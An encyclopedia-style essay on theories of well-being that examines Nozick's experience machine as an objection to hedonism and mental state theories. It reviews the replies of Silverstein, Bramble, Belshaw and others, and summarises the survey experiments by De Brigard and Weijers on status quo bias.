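# Nozick's Experience Machine and Parfit's Stranger as Objections to Hedonism and Desire Theories of Well-Being

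## What makes a life good for the person who lives it

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person who lives it. Theories of well-being are accounts of what that goodness consists in, and two thought experiments have strongly influenced the debate between them. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experience they like. Critics have used it ever since against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad for us in itself. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined wanting a sick stranger to recover and never learning that the stranger did. He used this case against the theory that a person's life goes better whenever anything they want comes about.

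How much each case proves depends on exactly what its target theory claims, and both theories are easy to misstate.

### Good for someone, and good in itself

A person can live an admirable life without benefiting much from it. Giving money to a development charity is morally good, and the money may be good for the people it reaches, but whether giving it is also good for the giver is a separate question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes. Similarly, the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, observes that it may not be a good thing when wicked people are well off, but they are still well off, which is part of what bothers everyone else. So a reader who recoils from an imagined life because it is cowardly or useless to others has not yet said that it is bad for the person living it.

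The second distinction is between what is good for someone in itself and what is good only because of what it leads to. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, points out that house fires make people worse off by causing other things, such as burns and grief, and that clean water makes people better off by improving their health. Their value is instrumental. Health may in turn matter only for what it allows a person to do or feel. The chain has to end somewhere in things that are intrinsically good for the person, and a theory of well-being is an attempt to identify them. Which jobs, marriages or medicines tend to bring them about is a question for psychologists and doctors.

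### Three kinds of theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, following *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, losing one's liberty and taking pleasure in cruelty.

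Early in the book Parfit remarks that all three theories count happiness as at least part of what makes a life go well, since people want to be happy and any sensible list would include happiness. Hedonists claim it is the only part. Even when two theories approve of the same lives, they can disagree about why. For example, a desire theorist can hold that deception is bad for people because they want not to be deceived, whereas an objective list theorist holds that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them.

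This scheme is standard but open to question. *Well-Being* treats it as something of a historical accident, since many philosophers saw the debate as one between hedonists and everyone else until desire theories emerged, particularly in the later nineteenth century. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification. But the first two kinds of theory matter most for Nozick's and Parfit's cases.

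Hedonism is appealing because hardly anyone doubts that agony is bad for the person in it, or that enjoyment is good for the person who has it. To test whether other things are also good for us, hedonists imagine someone who has a great deal of knowledge and many friends but enjoys none of it and has no wish for it to continue. Many people say this person is no better off for having them, and hedonists conclude that the value of knowledge and friendship lay in the enjoyment. Parfit objected that this reasoning assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge without enjoyment and enjoyment without anything worth enjoying may each be worth little, while the two together are worth a lot. Hybrid theories start from this possibility and hold that well-being consists in wanting or enjoying things that are also worth having.

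An older argument for hedonism is that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake, so only pleasure is good for them. The premise looks false, since parents want their children to be happy and not merely to enjoy the thought of it. The argument also needs a second premise, that only what people want for its own sake is good for them, and Heathwood notes that anyone who accepts it has already accepted the desire theory. Hedonism here is a claim about well-being, not about what motivates people. It also doesn't imply that people should spend their lives drinking and staying out late. The pleasure of working out a proof counts as much as any other pleasure of the same intensity and length, and it doesn't have the unpleasant after-effects of drinking.

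The desire theory draws on a different conviction, that what is good for a person must appeal to that person in some way. The philosopher Peter Railton called any view that denies this an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good. The desire theory meets this condition because whatever a person wants already appeals to them. It can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like universal goods, since nearly everyone wants them. Finally, it allows that someone who knows pleasure well but wants something else more is better off getting the other thing, which Heathwood finds plausible in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016).

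Economists had a more practical motive for adopting desire theories. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but anyone can observe choices. In 1920, Arthur Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and he used desires, measured in money, to estimate them. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of desires as welfare itself. For John Harsanyi in 1977, a person's own preferences were the ultimate test of what was good for them. This change was convenient for economics, but that doesn't show that the desire theory is true.

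### What pleasure is

To judge whether pleasure is all that matters, it helps to know what pleasure is. On one account it is a distinctive feeling, like an itch or nausea, except pleasant. Parfit thought this plainly wrong. He compared the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving a hard problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no feeling common to them all. He argued that they are alike because the person having each experience wants it at the time. Pains, likewise, are experiences that are unwanted while they last, and they are worse the more unwanted they are.

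Heathwood's best evidence is that people who take certain drugs report that the sensation of pain has not changed but that they no longer mind it. We would call these drugs effective painkillers, yet they would not work if the hurt were in the sensation itself. The painfulness of stepping barefoot on a tack does seem to belong to the sensation, but Heathwood suggests that this may be an illusion, in which the mind projects its strong dislike onto a sensation that is neutral in itself.

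Defenders of the view that pleasure is a distinctive feeling can reply to Parfit's list that pleasures might all be ways of feeling good and still differ as widely as red and blue, which are both colours. Another reply separates the pleasure from the sensations it comes with. The smell of sea air and the warmth of the sun are quite different sensations, but the same pleasantness accompanies each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes the debate as ongoing. One problem for the feeling view is that if pleasure is just one feeling among others, somebody could be wholly indifferent to it, and hedonists would still have to say that it made that person's life better.

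Parfit built his preferred form of hedonism, Preference-Hedonism, on the second account. In one of his examples, he can go to a party, with food, drink, dancing and friends, or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Knowing what both would be like, he prefers to read. The party might well be more pleasurable in the ordinary sense, but on Preference-Hedonism the evening with *Lear* can still be better, because it contains the experience he prefers. Parfit took a starker example from James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Euphoria is the more pleasant state by any normal standard, but on Preference-Hedonism thinking in torment was better for Freud. Parfit conceded that calling it "pleasant" would stretch the word too far, and advised Preference-Hedonists to say only that Freud's life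 went better because it went as he preferred.

Preference-Hedonism relies heavily on desires, but it differs from desire theories because it counts only desires about features of a person's present conscious life that the person could detect by introspection. Parfit supposes that he strongly wants other people not to deceive him. On Preference-Hedonism, he is better off if he believes that they are honest with him, whether or not the belief is true, because its truth makes no difference to his state of mind. Similarly, if Freud had only seemed to himself to be thinking clearly while his thoughts were muddled, those days would have been just as good for him on Preference-Hedonism.

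Preference-Hedonism is therefore a mental state theory, a theory on which two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside are equally good for the people who live them. Other mental state theories include the older hedonism of distinctive feelings and views on which some kinds of consciousness are valuable for reasons unrelated to pleasure. Replacing the distinctive feeling with preferences gives a hedonist a better account of Freud's choice, but it doesn't answer an argument that something outside the mind matters too. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), Heathwood argues that the most plausible hedonism and the most plausible desire theory are the same theory, because pleasure is the satisfaction of desire as it appears to the person who has it.

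### When a desire is satisfied

Ordinary desire theories count a desire as satisfied when what the person desires occurs. On this standard view, as Heathwood states it, the person need not know that it has occurred or feel anything about it. This differs from the everyday sense of "satisfied", in which a satisfied customer is one who feels content. Parfit uses "fulfilled" to mean the same thing as "satisfied" in the philosophers' sense.

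Suppose a woman posts a letter to her brother and wants it to reach him. If it arrives, her desire is satisfied, even if he never replies and she spends years assuming that it went astray. If it is lost and she happily believes that he read it, her desire is frustrated, although she feels just as she would if it had arrived. A desire is satisfied much as a belief is true, when the world matches it, regardless of how the person feels. On most versions of the theory, the strength of the desire determines how much its satisfaction is worth to her.

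A desire theorist can thus count a loss that the person never notices. This is a great advantage in the case of the experience machine, where a user who wants to write a novel only seems to be writing one. But under the same definition of desire satisfaction, the theorist must also count gains that the person never notices. Unless the theory is restricted, a stranger's recovery benefits a well-wisher who never meets the stranger again. Relaxing the definition to avoid this result would somewhat weaken the theorist's response to the experience machine.

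### How a case can count against a theory

Both thought experiments work as counterexamples. A theory of well-being is a general claim, so it implies a verdict on every life anyone can describe. If even one of those verdicts is false, the theory is false as it stands.

Heathwood gives a clear example of an objection to objective-list theories. Henry reads a philosophy book that names knowledge as one of the basic goods of life. Wanting a good life, he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He does not care about this knowledge, never will, and has no practical use for it. A theory on which knowledge is intrinsically good for everyone implies that Henry is better off for having it. Heathwood expects most readers to judge that he is not, and if they are right, the theory is wrong. An objectivist might remove knowledge from the list, but a critic can then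 tell a similar story about freedom or any other good that remains.

The weak point in any such argument is the step from "this verdict seems false" to "this verdict is false". Suppose someone longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. The simple desire theory seems to imply that eating it is in his interest. Many desire theorists respond by revising the theory to count only the desires people would have if they knew the relevant facts. Heathwood keeps the simple theory and questions the verdict, arguing that the objection confuses intrinsic good with overall good. Eating the pie is bad for the man overall, because it will make him ill and frustrate many of his other desires, and the simple theory is consistent with this. It implies only that getting to eat something he badly wants is good for him in itself, apart from its effects, which no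 longer sounds absurd.

Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Hedonism*, lists several ways hedonists can explain a verdict away. People may credit art or friendship with intrinsic value because these things reliably bring pleasure. They may mistake a moral judgement for a judgement about well-being. Or they may hold the belief because it is useful, for evolutionary or other reasons, whether or not it is true. Such explanations are easy to suggest, but each needs evidence that the suspected error actually occurs in the case being discussed. Some theorists instead accept the odd result. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and was willing to say that such a life could be good for the man.

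A theory of what well-being is has to hold in imagined cases as well as real ones, so these objections can't be dismissed just because their cases are fantastic. Parfit considered a version of that dismissal on behalf of desire theorists, who might say that what well-informed people in fact want is never bad for them. He thought the defence inadequate. Anyone who grants that in an imagined case a person would most want something bad for them has abandoned the theory for that case. People's reactions to fantastic cases may still be unreliable, since a reader can misjudge a life very unlike any they know, or fail to imagine it as described.

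## Nozick's experience machine and the argument against hedonism

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked what can matter to people other than how their lives feel from the inside. He closed the passage, which was not an essay on well-being, by saying that until we know what else matters to people, and whether it also matters for animals, we can't claim that only animals' feelings limit what we may do to them. Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he explicitly targeted the view that happiness is the only important thing in life.

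### The machine in 1974 and 1989

In the 1974 version of Nozick's thought experiment, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library, which businesses have compiled by researching many other people's lives. You then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. The arrangement is for life, and while you are in the tank you don't know that you are there. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

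The 1989 version drops the two-yearly breaks. You can program your experiences for any period, and Nozick asks whether you would do so for the rest of your life. This is a cleaner test because even a hedonist could refuse the 1974 version on the grounds that the breaks would be depressing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that when the philosopher Dan Weijers put the 1974 version to students, 9% of those who refused gave a reason to that effect.

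Nozick's other stipulations rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in as well, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. In 1974 he tells readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines, and in his 1989 version friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide them. You forget having entered, so knowing that your triumphs are artificial can't spoil them. If you like uncertainty, you can switch on a random device. You may feel some distress before plugging in, but Nozick asks how a few bad moments compare with a lifetime of bliss. He never explicitly says that the machine can't break down, but he describes it as giving any experience you want, and he says that worrying about whether anyone could build it misses the point.

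Nozick also sets aside the questions of whether you can know that you aren't already plugged in and whether the machine's experiences amount to a real world of their own. A life in the machine may well be better than a life of torture, but he asks whether it would be the best life, or tied for best, as it should be if all that matters about a life is how it feels.

### Nozick's reasons for refusing

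Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and in some cases they want the experience only because they want to do the thing. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in the tank for years is, he wrote, an "indeterminate blob". Such a person is neither brave nor kind nor witty, because there is no longer any fact about what they are like. Finally, the machine confines its users to a human-made reality, and many people want to stay open to something deeper. Nozick thought this explained why arguments over psychoactive drugs are so heated, since some people see the drugs as small experience machines and others see them as a route to a deeper reality.

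The claim about character is doubtful. A user who seems to see a friend in trouble and decides to help surely shows something about what he is like, even if there is no friend. Nozick would reply that users don't really decide anything, and in 1989 he said that a person on the machine would apparently make no choices. But Bramble (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, that the machine could improve the options a user seems to have and leave the choice to the user.

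Nozick then imagined further machines, each designed to supply what the earlier ones lacked. A transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, so long as they remain themselves. If only experience and character mattered, someone who used the transformation machine and then the experience machine would lack nothing. Nozick thought that surely nobody would do this. Their reason can't be that the experiences wouldn't suit the person, because the experience machine could be limited to experiences open to that sort of person.

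People may also want to make a difference to the world, so Nozick imagined a result machine, which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. If the machine cures the sick and writes the novel, anyone who still objects to using it must care about doing these things, not only about their getting done. Nozick didn't pursue the details, but he was disturbed that all the machines live people's lives for them. He suggested that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

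By 1989, contact with reality had become Nozick's main point. He asked readers what they would wish for their children. Few would choose the life of an artist who is fully satisfied but deceived, whose critics seem admiring but mock the artist in private, whose spouse seems faithful but is having affairs, and whose children seem loving but feel only hatred, even if the artist never finds out. Nozick also imagined everyone floating in the same tank and sharing one illusion. He thought this would be less lonely and perhaps less objectionable, but still objectionable.

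### Would you, should you, and would it be worse for you?

The experience machine raises three questions: whether you would plug in, whether you should, and whether life inside would be worse for you. The first calls for a prediction about your choice, and the second depends on everything that counts for or against plugging in, including your duties. Only the third bears directly on a theory of well-being. Discussions of the machine often conflate them, partly because Nozick presented the case as an offer to the reader.

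Jennifer Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, uses her own case to illustrate the gap between choice and well-being. She says that she would not enter the machine because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and being assured that they would be fine would be little comfort. Yet she is fairly sure that she would want to know even if knowing were not good for her. Her refusal therefore leaves open whether life in the machine would be worse for her. Settling that would require separating her self-interested desires from the rest, which she argues nobody can do without already having a theory of well-being.

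What someone should do depends on more than their own well-being. Nozick stipulates that others can plug in too, which is meant to deal with moral duties, but people also judge lives by other standards. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, observes that a life in a tank is unattractive and, on most accounts of human nature, leaves the central human capacities undeveloped. People may be reacting to these failings rather than to any loss of well-being. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would be nobler or more beautiful. Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and doubts that anyone can separate these reactions so neatly.

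Bramble proposes dropping the offer and asking about well-being directly, since he thinks Nozick asks what readers would choose only to get them to see something about well-being. Suppose the machine never fails. Is it best for oneself, a loved one or a stranger to spend the rest of life in it? Bramble says most people still answer no. This version no longer depends on how readers feel about power cuts or fanatics storming the building. Disgust at the tank and status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way, are harder to exclude, because they could distort judgements about well-being as well as lead someone to turn down an offer.

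### From what people prefer to what is good for them

The simplest argument against hedonism starts from what people care about. Silverstein finds it in Nozick's later text and sets it out roughly like this:

1. People care about things other than how their lives feel from the inside.
2. So how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters.
3. So there is more to well-being than happiness.

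Silverstein objects that "matters" changes its meaning during the argument. If it means only that people care about something, the second line follows from the first. But the third line follows from the second only if "matters" means that the thing is good for them. The critic of hedonism therefore still has to show that caring about something makes it good for the person who cares.

One could close the gap in the argument by assuming the desire theory, but hedonists reject that theory. Many philosophers who use the machine against hedonism also reject it, at least in its simple form, because people often get what they want and are no better off.

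A weaker premise is that desires nearly everyone shares are a reliable guide to what is good for people. Silverstein's first counterexample is wealth, which nearly everyone wants although plenty of people live well without it. A defender can answer that people want money for what it buys, and that only desires for things in themselves count as evidence. So Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. Nobody enjoys smoking, but the smokers all refuse when a charity offers a cure. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for these people. The example defeats the deduction because it shows that even shared desires for things in themselves can mislead. It doesn't show that they usually do, so a more cautious argument could still treat them as evidence.

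Nozick himself disowned the argument from desire in 1989. Contact with reality is important, he wrote, "whether or not we desire it", and that is why we desire it. Whether he had meant to refute hedonism in 1974 is less clear. The philosopher Fred Feldman has pointed out that the earlier passage never mentions well-being, and speaks only of what matters to us and what we would choose. Bramble replies that the later text says outright that plugging in is a question of value, and he reconstructs Nozick's argument without any premise about desires:

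1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. So hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, and its soundness depends almost entirely on its first premise. On Bramble's reading, Nozick doesn't argue for that premise but expects readers to find it obvious, as most have.

### The argument from the best explanation

Readers who don't find it obvious may want some reason to trust those who do. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out an argument, originally by Weijers and Vanessa Schouten, that uses people's preferences as evidence without treating them as proof. Slightly condensed, it runs:

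1. Judged only by how it feels from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people still prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them in itself.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them in itself is that reality is intrinsically good for people.
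5. It is rational to believe the best explanation of what we observe.
6. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are intrinsically good or bad for people.
7. So it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

The first premise is a stipulation of the thought experiment, and surveys can test the second. In Weijers's own survey, 84% of those who read the 1974 version preferred reality. The third and fourth premises are the most open to challenge, because each is a claim that one explanation is better than its rivals. The third fails if people refuse because they are frightened of the tank, and the fourth fails if they do value reality in itself, but only because of how human desires happen to form. This version of the argument also fits Nozick's remark that people want contact with reality because it is important, which is a claim about what explains a desire.

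An argument of this kind can make hedonism less credible without refuting it. In *How To Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2016) similarly concludes that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out. He thinks, though, that it works better as a comparison between lives that feel identical.

### Why the case threatens every mental state theory

Most objections to hedonism concern which experiences are valuable. Freud's choice to think in torment, for example, suggests that there is more to a good state of mind than pleasure. Similarly, in another argument from 1989, Nozick asked readers to compare a life of steadily increasing happiness with one of steadily decreasing happiness and the same total. Most people would prefer the first, and would even give up a little happiness to have it. This counts against the view that only the total matters. But the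 two lives feel different as they go along, so a theory concerned only with experience could add that improvement is good.

No such addition protects a theory from the experience machine objection, because the machine can supply whatever kind of experience the theory says is best. It can give a user a life that seems to improve every year, or one full of grief and insight. On the belief-based version of the desire theory, what benefits people is believing that they have what they want, and the machine can supply that belief too. Hawkins therefore argues that the case, if it works at all, works against every mental state theory. Philosophers dispute whether it also counts against ordinary desire theories.

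Some hedonists have responded to Nozick by revising how they value pleasures. Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism in which pleasure taken in something true adds more to well-being than the same pleasure taken in something false. Most of the pleasures in the machine are taken in something false, so this theory can deny that plugging in would be best. Wendy Donner has suggested that an authentic pleasure is a different and better experience than its imitation, even if the person having it can't tell them apart. Both proposals concede most of Nozick's point, since they allow facts outside the mind to make one life better than another that feels exactly the same.

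This breadth helps explain why philosophers have made so much of the case. Kawall, in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, called it something of a tradition to mention mental state theories and then dismiss them with a brief summary of Nozick. Weijers later listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that the experience machine refutes these theories.

The conclusion is narrower than many readers assume. Hawkins suggests thinking of a theory of well-being as a ranking of possible lives. Hedonism ranks life in the machine first, or at least as the best life anyone could choose. A critic of hedonism only has to deny it that rank, and may still place it well above many real lives. Her students often object that the machine would be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum with little hope of anything better. A critic can agree, and anyone who counts happiness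 as one good among several probably should. Nozick didn't object to occasional use of the machine, and he called happiness precious, "perhaps even preeminent", though only one important thing among others.

### Does the love of reality come from the pursuit of pleasure?

Silverstein grants that people care about reality for its own sake, but explains why in a way that is compatible with hedonism. Following Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he holds that desires grow stronger when they lead to happiness and weaker when they lead to unhappiness. Someone may take up philosophy because it is enjoyable, for example, and after a few years want to do it for its own sake, even when it is no longer fun. He adds what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism: people tend to find pleasure when they are absorbed in their work or their friends, but not when they aim only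 at their own pleasure. So over time, experience weakens the desire for happiness alone and strengthens desires for other things. One of these is a strong desire to stay in touch with reality, because deception nearly always ends in suffering.

If this account is right, people would recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true. They learned to value reality in a world where losing touch with it hurts, and the machine is an exception their experience has not prepared them for. Silverstein goes further and argues that all our desires trace back to happiness, and that the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing intrinsically good for us.

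According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure motivates people, and the refusal to plug in looks like a counterexample to that view. This objection seems mistaken, because Silverstein's claim is about where desires come from. He expects people to end up desiring things other than pleasure, so he would predict the refusal. He adds that happiness need only be a large part of the explanation. The same article accepts a weaker version of his idea, that a wish to avoid immediate distress partly explains people's answers, much as it keeps them away from the dentist.

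Bramble objects that Silverstein may have explained why people want contact with reality for themselves, but not how that desire leads them to judge that such contact is good for people in general. Bramble says he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for someone, yet he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. And if our history of rewards discredits this judgement, a hedonist has to explain which judgements about well-being it doesn't discredit, and why the judgement that happiness is good is one of them.

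The bolder conclusion has a further problem. A child whose parents pay her to practise the piano may come to love music. The payments explain how her love of music began, but they don't show that only the money was ever good for her. Similarly, people could learn to want friendship and knowledge through the pleasure these bring, even if pleasure isn't the only thing that makes them good for people.

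### Would the user survive?

Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and some philosophers have taken this more literally than he probably intended. If the person who enters the machine ceases to exist, the pleasures inside belong to somebody else, and a hedonist can agree that entering is bad for the person who enters. Bramble considers a version of this suggestion in which the machine has to erase the person's memory of plugging in, which breaks the continuity of their mind.

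He rejects it because a life inside the machine still doesn't seem best for you even when there is no memory to erase. Suppose somebody plugs you in while you are asleep, and you never knew about the machine.

Christopher Belshaw raises the deeper worry that most people know they are nothing special, and would find it odd if they suddenly seemed to be rivalling Proust as a novelist and attracting scores of admirers. To make such a life convincing, the machine would have to alter much more than one memory, perhaps so much that the original person would be gone. Entering the machine asleep doesn't help, because the new life would still clash with the user's whole idea of themselves.

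The usual answer is that Nozick's case takes the user's survival for granted. Nozick certainly required survival of the transformation machine, which can change people only in ways that leave them themselves, and in 1974 he assumed that the same person would come out of the experience machine every two years to choose again. Belshaw could reply that nobody can stipulate something impossible. But the argument against hedonism doesn't depend on the Proust example. The user could seem to spend twenty years learning to write before having any success, or could have a pleasant, ordinary life with fewer illnesses and quarrels than in reality. Hedonism implies that even this life would be better for the user than the real one, and those who find that wrong can't attribute their judgment to a loss of identity.

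### Could the machine supply the pleasures of love?

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, accepts that plugging in would not be best for a person but denies that hedonism implies it would be. He suggests that the machine might be unable to provide the full range of pleasures of love and friendship. People who don't love us get small things wrong. They are too patient or not patient enough, and they miss the moment when a joke would have helped. We may not notice, but over the years our experience is poorer for it. He illustrates this with *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who has unknowingly grown up among actors on a television set. Truman is miserable among these skilled performers and is drawn at once to the one woman who really cares for him.

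As further evidence, Bramble says that many people would happily enter a communal machine with their friends and families. He asks why, if contact with reality were what counted, other people should be the one part of reality that we can't do without. A critic of hedonism can answer that friends who meet inside a communal machine are real friends. Someone who thinks that real friendship is intrinsically good for people can therefore approve of that machine without supposing that contact with mountains or furniture is worth as much.

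An obvious objection is that Nozick simply stipulates these pleasures, since his 1989 machine offers the experience of loving someone and being loved in return. Bramble concedes that if a machine really could provide all the pleasures of love, it would be best to plug in. He gives little weight to the intuition against plugging in, because we have no clear idea how a machine could work out the right behaviour and so don't properly imagine that it does. Even if he is right, his reply requires the pleasures of love to be so great that no quantity of other pleasures could make up for losing them. Bramble acknowledges this difficulty in his survey of the debate. In his defence of hedonism he accepts the consequence, arguing that these pleasures are far more intense and varied than we can easily notice.

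Bramble describes a Same-Experiences Machine to show what happens when we do understand how the machine works. Assuming that the universe is deterministic, this machine calculates exactly how your life would have gone outside and gives you the same experiences, including every pleasure of love. Bramble finds that entering it would make no difference to his well-being, though he accepts that not everyone will agree. But the machine offers no more pleasure than ordinary life, so the case doesn't show whether a large gain in pleasure would make up for whatever a user of Nozick's machine loses.

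## Already inside the machine: survey experiments and status quo bias

Nozick asks people living in reality whether they would enter an experience machine. In 1994 Adam Kolber reversed the question, asking whether you would leave if you learned that you had been in a machine all along and that real life would be considerably less pleasant. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* traces this kind of reversal to Kolber and to a 2001 talk by the psychologist Joshua Greene.

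The choice is still between more pleasure and contact with reality. Someone who refused Nozick's machine because reality matters to them should want to leave Kolber's, even if life outside is somewhat less pleasant. Someone who refuses both to enter and to leave has chosen reality once and pleasure once, and the two answers are alike only in keeping life as it is. If most people answered this way, status quo bias would be a better explanation than the value of reality for the refusals Nozick relied on.

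Psychologists had already found this bias in more ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling in a survey. Many must have got the one they liked less, but only about 10% swapped, even though they could do so for free. Another study compared electricity customers who had reliable, expensive service with customers whose service was cheaper but failed more often. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of price and reliability, with one marked as their current service. About 60% of each group chose the marked combination, and 6% chose what the other group had. Weijers adds that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss, so a new life might have to be much better than their old one for them to want to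 switch.

### A visitor on Saturday morning

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, put the reversed question to undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. In his story, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses rings your doorbell one Saturday and apologises for a terrible mistake. Neurophysiologists have plugged your brain into an experience machine in place of somebody else's. Everything you have experienced comes from a program designed to please you, including the dull parts, which prepared you for some greater pleasure. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay, and he will remove your memory of the conversation. De Brigard varied what the visitor says about the real life:

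| The real life | Go back to reality | Stay in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 54% | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison in West Virginia | 13% | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist living in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| "Not at all like" your life so far (follow-up study) | 41% | 59% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prison figure as the result of the reversed case in general and doesn't mention the prison. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Weijers traces the figure to 3 of the 24 students who read the prison version. Few people, hedonists or not, would give up a pleasant life for prison, which takes away liberty, friends and projects as well as pleasure. The version with no description is closer to Nozick's question, and a slim majority of those who read it chose reality.

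The Monaco version is more informative because Nozick and a hedonist would both expect people to leave the machine for a millionaire artist's life, which is real and sounds more enjoyable than most. Half of them stayed, so they seem to have wanted to keep something other than reality or pleasure. De Brigard concluded that it was the life they already knew.

These studies were small. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that each of the first three versions was given to 24 students. With so few people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

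Reversing the case also moves the bias to the other side rather than removing it, because the machine is now the status quo, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. De Brigard's results can show that such a bias exists, but not how people would answer without it.

These results don't suggest that the bias explains everything, either. If people simply stuck with what they had, about as many should have stayed in the machine as kept reality in the original case, where 84% of Weijers's respondents did. Instead, about half of De Brigard's respondents left the machine when they knew nothing about the life outside, and 41% left when they knew only that it would be unlike their own. Some may have been curious or pictured a pleasant life, but something still outweighed any preference for the life they had. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still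 reads the reversed case as evidence of psychological bias and names risk aversion as another possible influence.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to design a case in which neither option was the status quo. In August 2012 he handed out anonymous surveys, each with one of seven scenarios, to four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original case, 66 preferred reality, the 84% mentioned above.

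Another group read about a stranger named Boris. Boris has just found out that someone has been switching him between reality and an experience machine, so that he has spent half his life in each. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now pick one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents had to say which choice was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and on society and assuming that the machine always works. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine.

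The intermediate scenarios suggest where this 40-point shift came from. In a later summary, Weijers attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger a past both inside and outside the machine. Only the last change isolates status quo bias. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, since we are less attached to a stranger's life than to our own, but it could affect people's answers in other ways.

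In an earlier, 2011 version of the survey, 75 of 124 students (about 60%) chose the machine for Boris. In that version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in the 2012 version they only felt as if they did. The difference between 60% and 55% is small enough to be chance, but the change of wording matters to anyone who thinks, as Nozick did, that people want to live their own lives.

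Bramble also claims that most people, asked directly whether plugging in would be best for someone, still say no. Weijers asked almost exactly this question about Boris, a stranger, and his respondents were divided. Bramble could reply that the question was still biased, because the unpleasant things in Boris's past had happened in reality.

Rowland also argues that the 55% need not be hedonists. They may think that contact with reality is good for Boris in itself, but that a large gain in pleasure is worth more. Rowland calls this view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism and argues that it fits De Brigard's figures as well, since far more people preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco. Similarly, Stevenson (2018) argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that people's answers to these cases are about trade-offs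 and pay-offs, and don't directly reveal what they think is valuable.

### Reality, or the people in it?

A preference for one's present life isn't always irrational. Basil Smith (2011), in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?*, argued that De Brigard's studies were faulty and his conclusions unfounded. According to Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, one of Smith's reasons was that people who leave De Brigard's machine lose their relationships and home and must start again, so those who stay are sensibly keeping things of value. When Smith ran his own version and stressed the need to start again, 71% chose to stay, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version.

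Weijers answers this with a case he calls the Trip to Reality, in which you take a pill and visit the real world, which is much like yours but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family turn out to be in machines of their own or not to exist, and your father isn't the man you know. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's case. If it is rational to go back for the sake of a family who exist only in a program, he says, then the life we experience matters more than the real one, which would support hedonism.

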